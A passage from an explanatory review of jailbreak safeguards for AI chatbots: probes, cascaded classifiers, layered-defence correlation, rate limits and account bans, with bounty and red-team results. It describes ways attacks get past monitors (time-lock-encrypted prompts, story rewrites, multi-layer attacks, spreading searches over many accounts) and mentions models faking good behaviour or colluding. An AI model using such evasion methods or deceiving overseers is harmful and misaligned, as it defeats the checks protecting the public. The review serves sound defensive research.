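ψ*ₜ* stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters, and σ turns the sum into a probability of harm. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of an openly available model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

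Two details of the training made a large difference. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the developers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns dangerous, weighting every token equally would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that paragraph. With the developers' weighting, the shared opening has little effect on training, so the probe can keep its score low until the answer turns dangerous. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the finished probe missed about 1.4% and nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model.

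When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second classifier, and the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a score before conversion to a probability, and is positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the total is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the answer. If the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.25 and the answer goes through. A confident enough score from either one can override the other. The combination performs better than either part alone, partly because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two text classifiers do. However, the probe's score alone determines which exchanges go to the classifier, so an attack that keeps that score low never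 reaches the classifier.

### Thirteen in 695,000 against one in 198,000

Anthropic put each design through its bounty programme, which now used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produces answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because the designs received different amounts of testing, they divided the number of such attacks by the number of queries the attackers sent.

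| Design | Computing overhead (older design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

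The compute saving is the most solid result here. The newest design's overhead is 3.5% of the older design's overhead, not 3.5% of the compute needed to run Claude. If the older design added about 24% to that compute, as in the 2025 paper, the newest one adds less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because one vulnerability is a very small number. Suppose the last design were exactly as easy to break as the oldest. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, gives the chance of finding one or none:

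$$P(X \le 1) = e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

A system that was no better would have done this well by luck about one time in eight. The case for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three designs that use them together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to those three would happen a little less than 5% of the time. The exchange classifier probably helped, but there is hardly any evidence that the last system is more robust than the two before it.

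The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest design to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, since the earlier paper had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made the attackers more effective. But it cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so some participants may not have bothered to finish such attacks, even though one that answers six of the eight still counts as a high-risk vulnerability. It is unclear from the published numbers which of these effects was larger.

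A footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters had found no jailbreak for that system that produced answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours is therefore weak evidence that experts would also fail.

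The refusal rate of 0.05% should be compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design in their own table. They compare it instead with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, which makes it look like a sevenfold improvement. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

The numbers do support the claim that universal jailbreaks against these systems now take a lot of time to develop. Against the older design, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions at half detail took a self-reported average of 27 hours. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. That is a lot of work for a casual attacker, but it wouldn't deter a funded group with a specialist on its staff.

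### OpenAI's monitor and Google's probes

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage does a simpler task. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI document that describes a similar first stage for biology. A topic is easier to recognize than a jailbreak, and because every biology question goes to the second stage, the first doesn't have to assess intent. The first stage is probably weakest when a user disguises the topic.

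The second stage, a model that reasons from a written policy, has its own limits. In a technical paper on gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model of the same kind, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better. The reasoning can also be slow and use a lot of compute, which is a good argument for putting a lighter filter in front of it.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's biology safeguards with expert attackers. Given enough time, the attackers could get the model itself to fail, but the reasoning classifier caught the serious cases, and the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. This is direct evidence that a safeguarded system can stop attacks that defeat its model. However, it only covers attacks OpenAI already knew about, and the cyber tests went worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body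 that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and it worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking whether the final fix worked.

OpenAI is also still hardening the model itself. It reports that new training techniques raised the refusal rate in its own cyber jailbreak tests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

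Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that read Gemini's activations on a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Long prompts were the first difficulty. A simple probe takes little compute, but it averages its scores over the whole prompt, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. If 100 of those tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. In the tests, this probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

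The remedy was to score short stretches of text and keep the highest score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. Keeping the highest score also risks false alarms, because a million harmless tokens contain many stretches that could trigger one. One of the other designs they tried flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the selected probe flagged about 1%.

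Google's researchers also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear positives and negatives and a full language model classifies the rest. When less than a tenth of requests went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model did when it classified every request alone, although the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They had another Gemini model rewrite each attack as part of a story, in a single attempt, and kept the rewrites that still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. The techniques' advantage is that they roughly match the accuracy of a large classifier at a tiny fraction of its cost.

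### Who gets refused

The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for the people most likely to be refused. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but hardly any requests to a general chatbot concern toxins or pathogens. If, hypothetically, 1% of traffic concerned these subjects and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of those requests. Published tests also suggest that refusals fall more heavily on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

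Kramár and colleagues give the clearest figures on false alarms in security work. They collected harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous breach happened or requests to check code for flaws. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%. The probe flagged only 0.7% of short harmless prompts that had nothing to do with security. The gap between the probe's two rates was partly deliberate, because when the researchers set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on an unrelated prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. Most companies would probably make the same trade, since ordinary users far outnumber security engineers, but it leaves the engineers with more false alarms.

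OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber monitors may flag valuable defensive work, and it offers verified defenders a separate programme with fewer restrictions. In biology, a mistaken block on an end user's identifier can last, because OpenAI can't currently unblock individual identifiers, according to its guide for developers. Neither document gives the number of legitimate researchers affected, which would be more useful than a more precise overall refusal rate.

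### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

All three companies save money by making the classifier, or at least its first stage, much cheaper to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, a classifier that uses much less compute than the model will miss some harmful prompts however it is trained.

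Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a fixed amount of computing that extra machines can't speed up. The standard puzzle takes a number *r*, squares it *t* times in a row, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*:

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The puzzle setter makes *n* by multiplying two primes, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. Suppose *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Someone without the primes has to start with 2 and square ten times in a row, modulo 77, to get 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves almost no work with numbers this small, but it saves nearly all of it when *t* is in the billions and *n* is so large that nobody else can find its primes.

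In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to the puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to do all the squarings needed to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the request and complies. The filter is assumed to run for much less time than the model, so it can't solve the puzzle. It therefore can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, and has to pass both or block both.

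The weak point in the argument is the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. They prove that such models exist, not that Claude or Gemini is one, and they admit that their example is contrived. They reply that contrived flaws in cryptography often become real. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

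The attacks with scattered fragments look like a crude version of the same idea, since the model did decoding work that the input classifier didn't do. Unlike the model in the proof, real models lose accuracy when they do this work, as the GPQA scores show. If future models get better at following elaborate instructions, they will probably lose less accuracy and so resemble the model in the proof more closely.

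An exchange classifier also reads the answer, which a theorem about prompts doesn't cover. Ball and colleagues have a separate result for outputs, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns answers whose harm nobody can recognize from the text in a reasonable time. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. An expert can usually recognize instructions for a weapon, though, unless the model disguises its answer as skilfully as the attacker disguised the question.

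A company could avoid the prompt theorem by using a guard as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the company could then drop the original model and use the guard instead, and that someone would still have to align the guard. This objection is good against a company that distrusts its own model, but weaker where the danger comes from users, because the company could have a second copy of the model check the first one's conversations. The obstacle is expense, since Kramár and colleagues say this could double the cost of the service.

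### Whether probes escape the proof

The theorem about time-lock puzzles formally doesn't cover probes that read a model's activations. It applies to filters that lack full access to the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to those filters. The puzzle defeats a filter because the filter lacks the compute to solve it. A probe can rely on the model's own computation, since the activations should contain some trace of the request's content once the model has decrypted it and begun to act on it.

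Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can't do a billion squarings in a row before it starts to write. It would have to spread them over a very long stretch of written working. A probe that reads only the prompt, like the ones in Google's study, would finish before the model had decoded the message. Anthropic's probe keeps reading while Claude writes, so it would still be running when the harmful request appeared.

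A safeguard can fail even if the proof doesn't apply to it. A linear probe only computes a fixed weighted sum of a model's activations, and a harmful request may affect those activations in a way that no such sum can detect. Like every other classifier, probes also learn from attacks that their developers thought of. The 42% of story attacks that got past Google's probe used no cryptography.

Probes also don't help one group that Ball and colleagues had in mind, outsiders who don't trust a model's developer and may want a filter of their own. Attaching a probe requires access to the model's activations, but many of the most capable models are proprietary, and outsiders can only send them prompts and read their answers. The theorem therefore still applies to the filters these outsiders can build.

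## Do stacked safeguards fail together?

Every safeguard misses some attacks, whether it sits inside the model or around it. Companies therefore use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This is called defence in depth. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. A second safeguard that misses the same attacks as the first therefore adds no protection.

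### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two layers check the same harmful prompts. The first misses a fraction *p₁* of them and the second a fraction *p₂*. The fraction that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i^2 = p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of a layer's results, which measures how much they vary from prompt to prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. The correlation is zero if their misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same prompts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

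If each layer misses 10% of prompts, then *s₁* and *s₂* are both √0.09 = 0.3, and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With independent errors, 1% of prompts get past both layers. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% with a correlation of 1.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks get past the first layer. A second layer that also misses 10% of all attacks would let through 10 of those 100 if the two layers' errors were independent, and 55 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Even then, the second layer is worth having because it stops nearly half of the attacks that reach it, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate its risk by a factor of more than five.

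### A lesson from redundant software

Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots had stacked safeguards. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can write the same program separately, and the system then compares the versions' outputs. This works only if the versions make different mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) briefly reviews the research. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently and found that they did not. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately developed versions can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others.

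The same can happen to safeguards that share no code and no training data. Let θ be the chance that a layer misses a particular request, so that θ is high for hard requests and low for easy ones. If two layers have the same θ for every request and otherwise err independently, the fraction that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where *p* is the average miss rate. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and each layer misses 2.5% of those, while it misses 40% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Together they miss 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%, more than three times what independence would give.

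In Littlewood and Miller's model, teams develop software versions in deliberately different ways, and the inputs that are hard for one version need not be hard for another. If each layer in the example had its own hard 20% of requests, with no overlap, the two together would miss only 0.44%, which is less than if they failed independently. The second layer therefore has to do well on the requests that are hard for the first, and developing it separately isn't enough to ensure that.

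### Seven safeguards around a small model

Researchers often recommend stacking safeguards around language models. But according to Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, nobody had measured whether any two of these safeguards fail on different inputs. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training:

- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks prompts and responses
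- two linear probes on the model's activations, one at a middle layer of the network and one at an early layer
- a filter for text that the model finds very improbable, and another for odd-looking tokens
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which runs the model on several scrambled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the responses

The attacker was a program that was given the safeguard's identity and searched for prompts that would get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmful requests and ran every search three times.

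They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. Are two safeguards vulnerable to the same requests, if the attacker can write a different prompt for each? Do they miss the same prompts? How often can an attacker get past the whole stack? Suppose an attacker wants instructions for a burglary. A prompt full of gibberish gets past the guard classifier, and a fluent prompt gets past the filter for improbable text. Both safeguards are vulnerable to the request, but each would stop the prompt that beat the other. To get past both, the attacker needs a fluent prompt that also beats the guard, and testing the safeguards separately can't show how easy that prompt is to find. The formula for two layers only covers misses on the same prompts.

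### The same attack with no safeguard

If someone attacks two useless safeguards separately, the attack will succeed on mostly the same requests both times because those requests are easy. The results will be strongly correlated even though neither safeguard did anything. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against the bare model. It succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62.

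The safeguards other than the guard classifier form 15 pairs, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons between runs on the bare model differed by up to 0.094. So no pair of safeguards clearly failed together more often than two runs of the attack with no safeguard. The safeguards still aren't independent, but the attack and the list of requests would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.6.

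Much of the correlation came from the difficulty of the requests, as the research on redundant software would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easy each request was by how often the attack succeeded on the model without safeguards. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size that refuses far more, the adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation. The attack succeeded on just 15% of requests there, and the correlation between undefended runs varied too much, from 0.17 to 0.50, for a useful comparison with the safeguards.

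These results are less informative about good safeguards than they look. On Vicuna, five of the six safeguards in the 15 pairs left the attack's success rate roughly unchanged, and the aggregator lowered it only to 65%. When safeguards do almost nothing, the correlation between their failures will resemble the correlation between two undefended runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where defences are weak.

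When two safeguards have very different failure rates, the correlation between their failures can't be high, so a low correlation doesn't show that they catch different attacks. The attack got past the guard classifier on only 3% of requests, and the guard's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. The filter for improbable text failed on 72% of requests. Even if those had included every request that got past the guard, the correlation would have been about 0.11, which is what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for that pair. The filter may well have caught nothing that the guard missed.

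The test on shared prompts could mislead in a similar way. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from one set of searches and ran every safeguard on all of them. Neither the filter for improbable text nor the early probe blocked a single prompt, so their correlation was exactly 1, which could be misread as evidence that they share every blind spot. Blocking many prompts doesn't prove that a safeguard is useful either. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800, but almost all of those would have failed anyway. Testing the bare model on the same prompts makes both mistakes easy to spot.

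### What got through the whole stack

A company most needs to know how often an attack defeats the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several stacks directly. They compared the results with a prediction made by attacking each layer alone and counting the requests on which every layer in the stack failed.

| Stack around Vicuna-7B | Attack success | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer |
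|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Improbable-text filter and odd-token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The full stack held the attack's success rate to about 2%, but the guard classifier achieved nearly that by itself. Without the guard, the attack got through the other six layers on 57% of requests. That is clearly worse than the predicted 47% and probably a little better than the 65% for the best of the six, though the error ranges for those last two results overlap. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The prediction was also too optimistic on Llama-2, where six layers let through 6.3% of requests instead of the predicted 1.3%. The best single layer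 there let through 5.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of the gap instead. The search is partly random, so it sometimes fails on a request where another try would succeed, and in the prediction that failure counts as a block by the safeguard. Two runs against the bare model, each succeeding on 74% of requests and correlated at 0.62, would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. The prediction for the two probes, which had almost no effect on the attack, was also 67%. Whatever the cause, a company that combined separate results this way would think its stack was safer than it is.

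The 2% also depends on the kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. It succeeded on only 22% of requests against the bare model, but it got past the guard classifier on 19%, about six times as often as the first attack. With the system prompt, which had made no difference to the first attack, the second succeeded on 7%. Testing with only the first attack would therefore have led someone to keep the guard and drop the system prompt.

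This is a better argument for stacking than the correlations are, because each layer did well against the attack that the other handled badly. It isn't conclusive, since a longer search of the second kind might have beaten both layers.

### More layers, more false refusals

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless requests. A stack of filters refuses a request if any layer does, so two layers that wrongly refuse fractions *r₁* and *r₂* together refuse

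$$r_1 + r_2 - P(\text{both refuse})$$

If two safeguards each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless requests, together they refuse 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Safeguards that work very differently may together catch more attacks, but they may also refuse a wider range of harmless requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack could refuse more harmless requests than its layers' separate refusals add up to. Of 100 harmless requests, Vicuna alone refused 8. When they tested the seven layers separately, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. On another benchmark, it refused 398 of 400 harmless requests.

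Nobody was searching for harmless prompts that the stack would refuse, so a lucky search can't explain this gap. The likely cause is that two of the layers do more than block requests. The system prompt changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator gives the model scrambled text. A model might answer a harmless question under either condition alone but refuse it under both. No company would release a system that refused 83% of harmless requests. Better tuning would surely lower that figure, but the company would have to tune the layers together.

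### Evidence from stronger checks

Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier is more encouraging, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the two pick up complementary signals. Each one catches more of what the other misses when their errors are less correlated.

However, this evidence comes from a fixed collection of jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts may find prompts that beat both safeguards. The middle probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts on Vicuna but none of the 300 that the search had adapted to it. Anthropic's probe is much more elaborate and keeps running while the model generates its response, so it may not have the same weakness, but the result is still a reason to measure correlation again after attackers have adapted.

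Yang studied checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, with no attacker adapting to the checks. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When a layer of fixed rules was paired with one of the judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors, although Yang says the data don't establish independence.

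### Ready-made guards against standard attacks

McKenzie and colleagues tested pipelines built from openly available parts. In each pipeline, a guard model checked both the prompts to Qwen3-14B and its responses. They tried three published attacks that were not adapted to the guard models. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack on each pipeline.

| Guard model | Unambiguously harmful requests | Broader set of harmful requests |
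|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 47% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 24% |
| Qwen3 with a written prompt | 9% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 with a written prompt | 0% | 12% |

Adding input and output checks can achieve very little. With WildGuard in both positions, one attack succeeded on every unambiguously harmful request, just as it had with no guard. Llama Guard was also weaker on these requests than on the broader set, which is worrying for a safeguard meant to prevent the worst harms.

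The best guard was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model given instructions and a few examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, a version of the same model that Google trained for moderation. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the attacks that still got past Gemma 2 involved requests with legitimate uses, which are easy to reword until they look harmless.

An attack designed for the whole pipeline had a 71% success rate on unambiguously harmful requests against the Gemma 2 version, compared with 0% for standard attacks. Both tests used the same classifiers, so the 0% reflected the limits of the standard attacks and was a poor guide to the strength of the stack.

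In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) advise companies to hide which layer blocked a request by making all refusals look the same and take the same time. Honest users may then find it harder to tell whether to reword a question, but the 71% result depended on knowing which layer had blocked a request. Companies should also keep their deployed classifiers strictly separate from publicly available models. An attack that the researchers had prepared on a different pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time. Finally, companies should test their systems with attacks designed to beat several layers, because even a weak stack can block every attack designed for a bare model.

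The 71% isn't an estimate for any commercial product. McKenzie and colleagues used small models and did not train their classifiers on large synthetic datasets, as Anthropic does. But the 15% refusal rate they allowed should have helped the defence. They also found vulnerabilities in the systems around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the problem extends beyond pipelines that researchers assemble themselves.

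### What makes layers diverse

Using models from different companies doesn't seem to help much. Yang found that judges from different developers overlapped in their misses about as much as judges from the same developer. Combining different mechanisms, such as fixed rules and a language model, looks more promising, but it helps only if the added mechanism catches something. The odd-token filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack worked very differently from the guard classifier, yet on Vicuna it blocked only 7 of the 800 shared attack prompts. Yang's rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in one set of cases that its rules weren't written for.

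Another way to make layers different is to give them different information. McKenzie and colleagues let their output classifier read only the response, so that a prompt that fooled the input classifier couldn't directly fool both. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the response, which improves its performance but exposes it to text the attacker wrote. Anthropic's bounty results suggest that this tradeoff was worthwhile in its system, but it might not be in a system whose input classifier is easy to manipulate.

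Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. But the pack caught nothing new when added to the original rules and any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the additional cases.

The formula for two layers shows that a weaker classifier can be the better addition. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of attacks, and the company can add one of two candidates. Candidate A also misses 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing layer's, so the pair misses 5.5%. Candidate B misses 30%, but independently of the existing layer, so the pair misses 3%. The company would pick A if it tested each candidate alone.

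### Shared failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems that don't cause harm, including harm no user asked for. They argue that no single method is reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe, so safety requires several. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures always coincided, the ten together would still fail 10% of the time, and a company would do better with one method that fails 1% of the time.

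The risk therefore depends on how much the methods' failure modes overlap. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, and they compared seven methods against seven such conditions. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share almost all of their failure modes. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and could fail if the model learned early on to fake good behaviour.

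They found a more complementary pair in debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations. In their table, the only definite failure mode the two share is that a model may apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations, a problem that affects six of the seven methods. It is still unclear whether debate works well enough in practice to be half of such a pair.

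Dung and Mai's comparison is a set of judgements that they call exploratory, and some of the entries are doubtful. For example, in iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Dung and Mai warn of deception and collusion between systems in their text, but mark the method as safe from both in their table. Two methods can also share a failure mode without their failures being highly correlated. Both may be at risk from a deceptive model, but one might fail nearly every time and the other only rarely. Methods that share no failure mode on the list could still fail together if some situations are hard for all of them.

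Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions over one that fails less often. Candidate B shows that this can be right. But choosing between A and B required both the miss rates and the correlation, and a table of which methods are prone to which failures includes neither.

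## What do rate limits, account controls and human review add?

Most of the layers in those studies check one request or conversation at a time. A stateful safeguard keeps track of earlier requests from a user or account. The simplest kind is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period. Others close accounts that collect too many flags, or refer those accounts to human reviewers. Stateful safeguards can be useful even if they miss most harmful requests, because an attacker usually needs many attempts to succeed.

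### Surviving many attempts

Suppose a safeguard detects each attempted jailbreak with probability *d*, and the company closes the account at the first detection. The account survives one attempt with probability 1 − *d*. If the attempts are independent, it survives *n* of them with probability

$$P(\text{survive } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-d)^n$$

| Chance of detecting one attempt | Survives 10 attempts | Survives 1,000 attempts | Survives 198,000 attempts |
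|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 1 in 400 million |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | practically never |
| 2% | 82% | 1 in 600 million | practically never |

Stateful safeguards that shut down an account once it is caught do much more to stop people from finding a jailbreak than from using one. Anthropic's bounty hunters made 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers while finding one high-risk vulnerability. A check that caught only one attempt in 10,000 would be useless as a filter, but an account that made that many attempts would almost certainly be caught. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may need only ten requests, and would probably get through them even with a 2% chance of detection each time.

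If the company closes every account after 50 attempts, an attacker who needs 198,000 attempts has to open 3,960 accounts (198,000 / 50). These would cost about $4,000 at $1 each, or about $79,000 at $20 each. Either sum might deter an amateur working alone but would not stop a government.

The figure of about 4,000 accounts is very uncertain because it is based on only one vulnerability. A standard 95% interval for the average search runs from about 36,000 attempts to nearly 8 million, or roughly 700 to more than 150,000 accounts. The vulnerability also fell short of a full universal jailbreak, which might take longer to find. The calculation assumes that the company can't link a new account to the closed ones, that the attacker keeps what they have learned when they move, and that the whole search has to take place on the live system. But McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks can transfer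 from one system to another, and a search on the attacker's own computer uses up no accounts.

The assumption that each attempt is detected independently is also doubtful. An average detection rate of 2% could mean that the safeguard detects 4% of attempts by half of all attackers and none by the other half. The second group would never be detected, although the formula gives every attacker the same negligible chance of evading detection over many attempts.

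Rate limits slow attackers without having to detect them. With a cap of 100 requests an hour, one account needs about 83 days of continuous use to make 198,000 attempts. A hundred accounts working in parallel finish in under a day, so the strength of a rate limit depends on how well the company controls who can open accounts.

### Repeated queries to image classifiers

The idea of watching for an attacker's repeated attempts comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels has to send thousands of nearly identical pictures to find a small change that fools the classifier. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing a compact description of every picture a user had sent. Their defence flagged a new picture if its average distance from the 50 most similar earlier ones was too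 small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

One standard attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. The defence can register at most one detection per 50 queries, so the maximum was about 294. The attack still succeeded every time, so a benchmark that reported only success rates would show the defence failing completely. Chen and colleagues counted accounts instead, because an attacker who loses an account at every detection needs 288 of them to fool the classifier once. They also disguised the queries to look less alike, and one family of disguised attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

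Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later attacked four defences of this type in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raising the success rate from close to zero to almost 100% on several collections of images. The attacks worked because each rejection or ban revealed something about which queries the defence considered too similar. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying a ban by a random number of queries to make this harder to work out. McKenzie and colleagues advise making all refusals look alike for the same reason.

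Feng and colleagues also point out that attackers can trivially defeat tracking by account because extra accounts are cheap. One of the four defences, Blacklight, avoided this problem by comparing queries across all accounts. It cleared its memory once a day, and its developers had estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to succeed. The adaptive attacks beat it within a practical number of queries.

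A stricter threshold catches more attacks, but it also flags honest users who send similar pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how much such a defence can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

These results only partly apply to chatbots. An automated search for jailbreaks may send thousands of variations on one prompt, much like an attack on an image classifier. But a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can change approach completely between attempts, and honest users also reword a question when the first answer is bad. Similar requests are therefore weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier, and a safeguard has to judge what the requests have in common.

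### Repairing the filter after a breach

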